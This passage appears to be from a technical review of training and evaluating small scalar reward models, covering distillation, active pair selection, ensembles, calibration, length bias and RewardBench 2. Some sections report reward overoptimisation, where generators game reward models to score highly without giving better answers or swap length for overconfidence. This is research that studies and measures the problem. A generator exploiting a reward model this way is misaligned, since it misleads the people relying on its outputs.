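The first term is the error in the margin, which determines the ranking. The second is the error in the pair's overall level. Suppose the teacher's scores are 9.1 and 8.3 and the student's are 5.1 and 4.3. Both margins are 0.8, but the squared errors add up to 32, all from the second term. If the teacher is itself a Bradley-Terry model, its overall level for each prompt is arbitrary, so training the student to match it is wasted effort. Training on the squared difference between the two margins avoids this. Learning the level is useful when scores can be compared across prompts.

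Search engines provide a well-documented example of the second approach. In Hugging Face's *Introducing the Ettin Reranker Family* (2026), Tom Aarsen describes six encoders that score how relevant a document is to a query. For the question "Where was Apple founded?", the 32-million-parameter model gives 11.4 to a sentence about the company and 3.0 to one about the Fuji apple. These encoders have the same structure as a scalar reward model, with a query and document in place of a prompt and response, but they score search relevance rather than human preference between answers.

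The teacher was a reranker with 1.54 billion parameters. Aarsen trained each student for one pass over about 143 million query-document pairs, using squared error on the teacher's raw scores, which ranged from about −12 to 22. He then had each model reorder the top 100 results from six first-stage search systems. NDCG@10, the quality measure below, is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results, with a maximum of 1. The speeds are for one data-centre graphics card.

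| Model | Average NDCG@10 | Pairs scored per second |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 17 million parameters | 0.5576 | 7,517 |
| Student, 32 million | 0.5779 | 6,602 |
| Student, 68 million | 0.5915 | 4,913 |
| Student, 150 million | 0.5994 | 3,237 |
| Student, 400 million | about 0.609 | 1,738 |
| Student, 1 billion | 0.6114 | 928 |
| Teacher, 1.54 billion | 0.6115 | 387 |

The largest student matched its teacher while running more than twice as fast, and the 150-million-parameter student kept 98% of the teacher's score. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Aarsen used the same benchmark to choose between the last two candidate checkpoints of each model. A 4-billion-parameter reranker scored 0.6367, and he expects that closing this gap would require a stronger teacher.

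He also found that first-token pooling beat mean pooling, which surprised him because the Ettin encoders share ModernBERT's limited attention windows. With 143 million examples, the encoder has plenty of data to learn to collect information in the first token, so the result may not hold for 2,000 comparisons.

The teacher may not rank responses as the annotators do. If it agrees with them on 70% of comparisons, a student that copies it perfectly will also agree with them on 70%, however many responses the teacher labels. The student also inherits biases such as favouring long answers. A team should therefore test the teacher on the human comparisons already collected before paying for any labels. If the teacher does well, the student can train on the teacher's labels first and then on the human ones, with enough human comparisons kept back for testing.

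### Getting more training examples from each label

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) tried to get more out of 3,000 comparisons. Their model is a generative judge, a decoder that reads both responses, writes out its reasoning and then names the better one, so it is not a scalar reward model.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct first judged every comparison several times, without seeing which response people preferred. Judgements that matched the human label were accepted and the rest were rejected. Each accepted judgement was then paired with each rejected one, so if two of five judgements were right, one human label gave 2 × 3 = 6 training pairs. The model learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator to favour one text over another without a separate reward model. Pairs of confident judgements counted for more, with confidence measured by the probability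 the model assigned to its own reasoning.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Bradley-Terry model started from the same decoder and used the same number of comparisons.

| Test set | Untrained judge | Bradley-Terry model | GFRIEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 65.0 | 61.2 | 80.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.9 | 46.7 | 72.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.4 | 44.2 | 72.1 |
| Medical questions | 51.0 | 68.0 | 83.0 |

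The Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing, which would score about 50%, on two of the four test sets. Zhao, Bai and Zhao repeated the comparison with three other decoders, and the Bradley-Terry version scored between 43% and 48% on those two sets each time. Either the training went wrong or its data contained preferences that conflict with these tests, so the large gap between the two methods is weak evidence against scalar reward models. The improvement over the untrained judge, 6 to 15 points on the general tests and 32 on the medical one, is more convincing.

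The medical test is the most relevant to a small project because it used 3,000 training comparisons from a single domain. With 500 comparisons kept for validation, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 3,000 general comparisons are less typical of small datasets, since the researchers selected them for quality from a curated set of about 80,000.

The method also multiplies labelling mistakes, because one wrong human label causes every sound judgement of that comparison to be rejected, and all the resulting pairs reinforce the same error. An encoder can't write judgements, so it can't use this method directly, but a judge trained this way could serve as its teacher.

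### Choosing which pairs to label

When a team has 20,000 unlabelled pairs but can afford only 500 more labels, active learning uses the current model to choose which pairs to label. The team labels them, retrains the model and repeats the process if money remains.

The oldest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. But a prediction near 50% can mean either that the model hasn't learned the relevant feature or that the two responses are equally good. In the second case, the label is nearly random. An ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, can help distinguish these cases. A label is likely to be informative when the models confidently disagree, but it may not be when they all predict 50%.

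Information-based selection asks how much a label would pin down the head's weights. For a linear head, let δ be the difference between the pooled vectors of the two responses and p the predicted probability that the first one wins. The Fisher information of a set of pairs is

I = Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ,

and a D-optimal selection is the set with the largest determinant of I. The determinant rewards variety. Suppose the vectors have two entries and p is 0.5 throughout. Two pairs that both have δ = (2, 0) give a determinant of zero, because they reveal nothing about the second weight. Replacing one of them with a pair that has δ = (0, 1) raises the determinant to 0.25.

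Near-ties turn out to be poor choices by this measure. With a single weight equal to 1, the margin is δ and the information is δ²p(1 − p):

| Difference δ | Predicted probability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

A pair is most informative when the model's predicted probability of ordering it correctly is 92%. A pair with closer scores provides little information about the weight, and the outcome of a pair with a larger difference is almost certain in advance. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) similarly recommends varied pairs with moderate differences in score. It compares eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design methods applied to the last layer, including D-optimality, performed best and most consistently.

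In one study, labels were more useful when annotators compared responses to different prompts. These comparisons also provide the missing information about how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. But they are harder to judge, because an annotator may have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling pairs whose estimated rewards are closer together. They want the model to order every pair correctly, so they look for pairs whose margin could still have the wrong sign. A margin of 3 with an uncertainty of ±2 is safely positive, but a margin of 0.2 with an uncertainty of ±0.5 is not, so they would label the second pair even though its uncertainty is smaller. They report more accurate reward models and better best-of-n selection than existing methods gave. Their theory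 assumes that the features are fixed and that no pair is an exact tie, but real preference data does contain ties.

The most extensive test against random selection favours choosing pairs with large differences between responses. Melikidze and colleagues collected responses from 30 language models to about 60,000 prompts and used each selection rule to choose one pair per prompt for the judge to label. They then trained a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter decoder on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. Most items there have four responses, so guessing scores about 25%.

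| How the pair was chosen | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible difference in quality | 62.9 |
| DRTS: one response that seems good, one that seems bad, with some randomness | 60.2 |
| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about the winner | 58.7 |
| Random | 56.8 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong response and its closest rival | 52.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two responses that both seem good | 51.4 |
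| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 39.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise, so by their standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than random selection. Choosing pairs with two strong responses was clearly worse. The best rule beat random selection by 6.1 points. The researchers suggest that pairs with a wide gap in quality give clearer labels, while the reward model learns little from two strong answers. Pairing a small model with a large one (last row) guarantees a gap, but the data has so little variety that the reward model learns much less.

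The paper's main claim, that a well-chosen sixth of the data is enough, applies to fine-tuning generators. Reward models improved slowly as selected pairs were added, and needed 40,000 of them to match the results from the whole original dataset. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a budget of 500 pairs.

Two other studies also cast doubt on active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random and uncertainty-based selection, with the same number of labels for each, as a generator learns from the labels by DPO. It finds that random selection is hard to beat. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, active selection often helped when a program supplied perfect labels. With labels from crowd workers, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. Noise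 in the human labels may be the cause, since selecting difficult pairs also selects those that people judge least reliably.

With a few hundred labels, labeling clearly different responses to many prompts is less risky. Shen and colleagues counted two responses as different when their vectors from a small public embedding model had a cosine similarity below 0.8, which doesn't require a trained reward model. However the training pairs are chosen, the test set should be a random sample, or the accuracy measured on it won't apply to ordinary pairs.

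### Removing bad labels

Filtering works best on a large pool. For *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected about 80,000 comparisons from much larger public collections and trained reward models that topped RewardBench at the time. When Melikidze and colleagues kept Skywork's prompts but replaced its response pairs with ones chosen by active selection, the original pairs still produced a better reward model.

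A team with 2,000 comparisons has much less to spare. By the rule given earlier, N labels with an error rate of ε are worth about N(1 − 2ε)² perfect ones. With an error rate of 16%, 2,000 labels are worth 925. Removing 400 of them at random leaves the equivalent of 740. Filtering breaks even if about 128 of the 400 removed labels are wrong, or 32%, twice the error rate of the whole set. If the removed labels include 160 of the 320 errors, the remaining 1,600 labels are worth 1,024, a gain of 11%.

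Suspicious labels are fairly easy to find by splitting the data into five parts, training on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every comparison has a margin from a model that didn't train on it. The comparisons with the most negative margins are the most likely to be errors, but they also include the hard cases that are most useful for training, such as a short correct answer that beat a long wrong one. Deleting those would reinforce the model's bias towards length. Having a second annotator recheck the 100 most negative comparisons takes a few hours and keeps the hard cases.

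### Combining several models

Reward models trained with different seeds often agree on ordinary responses and disagree on strange ones. An ensemble uses that disagreement as a warning. Suppose five models score two responses:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.5, 3.9, 4.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

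Averaging picks B. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, and the variance penalty both pick A. These two rules give up some possible gain to avoid responses that only some of the models score highly.

Both cautious rules require first subtracting each model's average score over the candidates for a prompt, because each model has its own arbitrary zero point for every prompt. Without this step, a model whose scores are 10 points lower would always supply the lowest score. The models' scales should also be similar.

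Averaging helps only as far as the models' errors differ. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of K models has variance

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6s², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5s².

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n and improved the result by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original generator.

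In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, and that ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But generators still got high scores without giving better answers, because every member made the same mistakes. If the training data favours long responses, every member will favour them too, so their agreement is not good evidence that a long response is better.

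A developer who has already trained five models with different seeds to compare settings can use them as an ensemble without further training. Using different encoders, such as DeBERTa, ELECTRA and ModernBERT, is closer to the version that worked better for Eisenstein and colleagues, though they didn't test that mixture. Scoring with five models takes five times the computation. Melikidze and colleagues avoided most of that extra computation by putting many small heads on one frozen network, but they used the ensemble only to choose pairs for labelling. Heads on the same network all miss whatever it fails to represent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate encoders.

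## How can one tell what a small reward model has learned?

Five models in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong, so a developer still has to test against judgements not used in training. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. This is simple to compute, but the result is easy to misread when the test set is small.

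### The precision of an accuracy figure

Suppose a model orders 130 of 200 held-out pairs correctly. Its accuracy p is 65%, and with n independent pairs the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.65 × 0.35/200) = 0.034.

If a reward model scores 65% on 200 test pairs, the 95% interval is 6.6 points either way, so its accuracy on similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 72%. With 1,000 pairs the interval shrinks to 3.0 points, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,200 pairs.

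Testing two models on the same pairs compares them more precisely than using separate test sets, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, only the first model is right on 40 and only the second is right on 60. The second model leads by 20 pairs, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 60) = 10 pairs, or 2 points. With separate test sets of 500 pairs each, the standard error would be about 3 points. A lead of two standard errors is moderate evidence for one planned comparison, but weak evidence if the developer tried ten settings and is reporting the best.

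These formulas assume independent pairs. If the 200 pairs come from only 50 prompts, with four pairs each, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The interval then widens from 6.6 points to 9.1. To account for the correlation, the developer can use a bootstrap that draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this a thousand times to see how much the accuracy varies.

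### Splitting by prompt

All pairs from one prompt belong in the same set, either training or test. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses, and the developer assigns each of the six resulting pairs to the training set with a probability of 80%. Then in 92% of the test pairs, both responses also appear in training pairs. A model that has learned to score A above B and B above C needs to learn little more to score A above C, so its accuracy on that pair overstates how well it will do on new prompts.

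Reworded copies of training prompts in the test set inflate test accuracy just as exact copies do, and they are harder to find. A stricter test also keeps one source of responses out of the training data. If the model will later judge text from a new generator, test pairs from that generator are more informative than further pairs from the old one.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even a perfect model can't reach 100% accuracy when the annotators disagree. Shen and colleagues cite a 73% agreement rate between annotators for general instructions. The highest possible accuracy at that rate depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

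The best possible model always picks the majority's choice. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them agree 73% of the time, and that model matches a single annotator's label 84% of the time. But if annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them also agree 73% of the time, and the best possible model matches a single annotator's label only 73% of the time.

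An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. Collecting five votes on each of 100 test pairs gives a rough idea of which. Testing against the majority vote also raises the limit, because one person's mistake matters less.

### Baselines that expose shortcuts

A model can score well above 50% without having learned what the annotators cared about. Three cheap baselines help detect this.

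One baseline is a rule that always picks the longer response. If that rule gets 62% of the test pairs right, a score of 64% is little evidence that the model learned much besides length. Splitting the test pairs by whether the longer response is better gives a clearer measure. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, defines length bias as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is.

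Suppose the longer response is better in 130 of 200 pairs, and a model gets 110 of those right but only 28 of the other 70. Its overall accuracy is 69%, but its length bias, the difference in accuracy between the two groups, is 45 points (85% − 40%). On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would be about 62%. The same study found a similar effect for judges that favour more informative answers even when these are wrong. They scored above 65% when informativeness was misleading in 32% of the items, but only slightly better than chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

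Length is only one possible shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, and measures how many of a response's tokens come from the prompt. A developer can fit a logistic regression that predicts which of two responses is preferred from the differences in these measures. If the regression is nearly as accurate as the encoder, the encoder may have learned little beyond these surface features.

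The second baseline removes the prompt. A model that scores answers for correctness should do much worse without the question, but one that scores politeness might not. narinzar's DistilBERT model, for example, learned a rule about length and politeness that doesn't involve the prompt. Training a second model on responses alone is fairer than blanking the prompt at test time, which gives the original model an unfamiliar kind of input.

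The third baseline uses shuffled labels. The developer puts each prompt's responses in a random order of preference, forms the pairs, splits them as usual and trains. Because the labels are random, test accuracy should average 50% over several runs. If it is consistently higher, information is leaking from the training set to the test set, perhaps because the split separates pairs from the same ranking. Several runs are needed because a single run can stray from 50% when the random labels happen to favour long responses.

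### Length bias in existing reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias while holding correctness fixed. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they used an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the two correct versions to the incorrect one equally often. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model preferred each correct version to the incorrect one.

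| Reward model | Ordinary correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

The DeBERTa encoder could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. It chose the correct solution far more often when that solution was also the longer one, so a benchmark in which good answers tend to be longer would make it look competent.

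The four decoders show the opposite pattern and lose between 7.5 and 25 points on the wordy versions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that was curated to remove the preference for long answers and seems to have overcorrected. Some of the drop could be justified, since a language model wrote the longer versions and may have added mistakes.

Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.611 for DeBERTa and 0.267 to 0.465 for the decoders. These correlations don't prove a bias toward length, because longer answers are sometimes better. They also combine prompts that call for long answers with prompts that don't, while best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. With 64 candidates per prompt, the correlation within a prompt averaged about 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

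The researchers then removed length from the models' internal vectors. They subtracted the average vector of the ordinary solutions from that of the wordy ones and scaled the difference to length 1, which gives a direction d. Each pooled vector h becomes

h′ = h − (d·h)d.

For a bare linear head with weights w, the new score w·h′ equals [w − (w·d)d]·h, plus any bias, so the correction takes a single change to the head and no retraining. In DeBERTa, it cut the correlation with length from 0.611 to 0.067, and accuracy on the wordy solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Accuracy on the ordinary ones was 45.8%. Without length, the model had almost no way to recognise a correct solution.

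Small edits can reveal other biases. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, and by 9.4 for DeBERTa. When the user suggested a wrong answer, DeBERTa favored that answer on 63% of the questions it otherwise got right. A developer can run similar tests on a few hundred responses, varying one feature at a time and recording how the score changes.

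Adjusting the training data is another remedy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less weight to pairs whose preferred response was longer and more to pairs whose rejected response was longer. This raised accuracy on its hard test items.

### What the pooled vector contains

Huo and colleagues froze several reward models and trained a small classifier on each model's final vector to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier version of the harmlessness task, a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma reached 54.5%, while a Gemma decoder of similar size without reward training reached 68.7%. Preference training may have removed information about harm, although the two models started from different generations of Gemma.

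A 13-billion-parameter model also scored exactly 54.5% on that task, which suggests that both classifiers always gave the most common label. Probe accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy of always giving that label. A probe also shows only what information the vector contains, which the head may not use, so probes can complement the edited-response tests but can't replace them.

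### One encoder on familiar and unfamiliar data

EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a model card from August 2026, reports the model's failures in unusual detail, though nobody else has confirmed the developer's figures. The developer put a one-output head on DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 184 million parameters, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss for one epoch on 60,700 pairs, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by a large language model.

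| Model and test | Size of test | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalForge, UltraFeedback test pairs | 1,987 | 70.3% | 50% |
| EvalForge at 5 × 10⁻⁵, same pairs | 1,987 | 51.0% | 50% |
| OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large, same pairs | 1,987 | 60.1% | 50% |
| EvalForge, one person's votes | 15 | 40.0% | 50% |
| EvalForge, RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 25.3 | about 25 |

The first result has a 95% interval of 2.0 points either way, so the model learned something about UltraFeedback's labels. The model trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ did not, since its accuracy of 51.0% is within one standard error of chance. That rate is within the range the BERT studies used, so the failure is a reason to check accuracy early in a run. One failed run isn't enough to tell whether the learning rate or an unlucky seed caused it.

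The model beat OpenAssistant's encoder by 10.2 points, although OpenAssistant's has 435 million parameters. The gap is nearly seven standard errors, even ignoring the gain in precision from using the same pairs, so chance doesn't explain it. It probably comes from the training data, because EvalForge trained its model on other UltraFeedback pairs, which share the test pairs' mix of prompts, annotator and habits of style, while OpenAssistant trained on four other datasets. The test therefore measures how well each model fits UltraFeedback, not which is the better judge in general. On RewardBench 2, which is new to both, OpenAssistant's encoder scores higher, at 32.0 to EvalForge's 25.3. A fair comparison of the two encoders would require training both on the same pairs.

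In the human test, one person cast 15 blind votes on responses from two other language models. The model's preferences matched 6 of them. If its true rate of agreement were 50%, it would match 6 or fewer 30% of the time; at 70%, it would do so 1.5% of the time. The votes are therefore evidence that the UltraFeedback accuracy doesn't carry over to this person, but they don't establish that the model is worse than chance. According to the card, a learned preference for long, elaborate answers may be responsible. Fifteen votes are too few to test that, and both the judge and the source of the responses differed from those in UltraFeedback.

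Individual tastes are hard for larger models to predict too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models' agreement with individual people's preferences. A 1-billion-parameter Skywork model scored between 62% and 71% across three subject areas, and no model exceeded 76% in any of them.

An audit also found that EvalForge's server accepted inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, although the limit in training was 512. At least one input was longer than 512 tokens in 39% of the test pairs. Accuracy at the longer limit was 70.5%, so the mismatch did little harm, but the developer had to measure accuracy to find that out.

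### From a margin to a probability

To measure the model's confidence, a developer can convert the margin m into a probability with σ(m/T), where T is the temperature. To find T, the developer freezes the model and minimises the average of −log σ(m/T) over held-out comparisons. A temperature above 1 reduces overconfidence without changing accuracy.

EvalForge found a temperature of 1.167. In its worked example, the prompt asks what causes the seasons. The answer about the tilt of the Earth's axis scores −1.090, and the answer that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer scores −2.313. The margin is 1.223, and

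σ(1.223/1.167) = σ(1.048) = 0.740.

The uncorrected probability would be 77.3%. The 74% is an estimate of how often UltraFeedback's AI annotator would prefer the first answer in pairs with this margin, not the probability that the answer is correct or that a human reader would prefer it.

A single score can't be interpreted this way. Applying the same formula to the first answer's score alone gives σ(−1.090/1.167), or 28%, even though the answer is right. Adding 5 to both scores would raise that to 97% and leave the comparison at 74%. Such a shift doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so the 28% reflects an arbitrary zero point.

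Expected calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from observed frequencies. The developer groups the test pairs by the probability that the model gives to the response it favours, finds the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

| Pairs | Average probability | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
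| 400 | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| 200 | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

In this invented example, the error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.056. Small test sets inflate the measured error. If 200 pairs fall evenly into ten groups between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated model shows an error of about 0.07 by chance. A team with few test pairs should use three or four groups.

A model can have low calibration error without being useful. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the noise pulled the probabilities towards 50%. A model that gives every pair 50% has no calibration error if the order within each pair is random. The model that learned the rule about length and politeness also had a low error, which narinzar reports as 0.0078.

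Calibration also holds only for data like that used to fit the temperature, T. Dividing by T can shrink every margin, but it can't correct a model that scores the wrong response higher on a new kind of prompt. Refitting T on a few hundred comparisons from the actual task takes little work, since it estimates only one number.

### What RewardBench 2 tests

A public benchmark can test a reward model on unfamiliar data without further labelling. *RewardBench 2* draws about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from real users' previously unpublished conversations, and checks its prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluation sets. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and succeeds only if the correct response gets the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

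Best-of-four accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy for the same model. If correct and incorrect responses have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a model that orders 70% of pairs correctly picks the correct response out of four about 47% of the time.

The Ties domain instead uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The score depends partly on whether every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.0 and the wrong answer "brown" at 1.8 meets the first condition but not the second.

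The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table includes the highest-scoring model in the benchmark's paper, a Skywork decoder with 8 billion parameters.

| Domain | Prompts | The correct response | EvalForge, 184M | OpenAssistant, 435M | Skywork, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 28.8 | 38.5 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets an exact constraint | 23.1 | 26.9 | 66.3 |
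| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 47.1 | 50.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Handles a risky request properly | 35.8 | 36.7 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 15.8 | 27.7 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several | 1.4 | 12.0 | 81.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 25.3 | 32.0 | 84.1 |

EvalForge concludes that its model is at the random floor, but the model's scores differ clearly from chance in some domains. The average includes the Ties score, which has a much lower chance level than 25%, and without it the average is 30.1. The model is more than five standard errors above chance in mathematics and safety, but more than four below in Focus, so it systematically prefers responses that miss the question there. A preference for elaborate answers could cause this, since the incorrect responses in Focus are fluent answers to slightly different questions. Comparing the lengths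 of the responses it chose with those of the correct ones would be a first check.

Small size alone doesn't explain the encoders' low scores. In their own runs of RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured 26.4 for OpenAssistant's encoder and 69.8 for Skywork's decoder with 0.6 billion parameters. The two models differ in architecture, pretraining and preference data, so we can't infer from the gap how well an encoder would do with Skywork's data. Progress among the highest-scoring models of this kind seems to have slowed. In a comparison table in *Skill-RM* (2026), from a year after the benchmark appeared, the highest RewardBench 2 score among scalar and other trained reward models is still 84.1.

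The score of 26.4 also conflicts with the official 32.0 for the same encoder, and the researchers' 89.4 for the leading Skywork model is higher than the official 84.1. Differences in set-up can therefore change a score by several points. EvalForge's developer found that the benchmark's standard text format left out the separator between prompt and response, and had to register a format that matched the training data. It is safer to reproduce a published score before reporting a new one. *UltraBERT* (2026) did this for a set of language-understanding tasks, and its averages came within 0.2 points of another encoder's published results.

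### Whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

There is encouraging evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87, so the benchmark accounts for about three quarters of the variation between models that range from poor to excellent. It is less reliable for choosing between two models that are a few points apart. Scores for individual domains help when the domain resembles the task, as the mathematics score did for mathematical problems and code.

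Benchmark scores were less closely related to results in reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter generator, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all brought the generator's average to around 60.3, which matched a comparison model trained by DPO on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse; these came from a different base model than the generator or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the leading model.

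All 17 reward models used the generator's tokenizer, so none was an encoder such as DeBERTa. The experiment therefore did not directly test how well an encoder's score predicts reinforcement learning results. Its finding about mismatched models is still a reason for caution, because an encoder never shares a base model with the generator.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the earlier RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Once developers tune their models towards a benchmark, a higher score may reflect features of the benchmark that don't matter elsewhere.

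### Testing the responses that a model selects

Even a well-built test set contains only responses collected in advance, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for the responses the reward model scores highest. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how a test set can therefore miss a failed correction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the generator also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the penalty.

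Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. Two reward models can order every pair in the test set identically and still differ on responses outside it, which are the ones selection favours. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a move. They recommend selecting or training with at least two generators, then measuring changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

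A small team can test a reward model without reinforcement learning. The team generates 16 responses to each of 100 new prompts, takes the one the model scores highest for each prompt, and asks people to compare it with a randomly chosen response without telling them which is which. If the top-scoring response wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 50% to 70%, so the benefit is probably real but could be very small. Comparing the average length, formatting and tone of the top-scoring and random responses requires no more human ratings and shows what else the model selects for.
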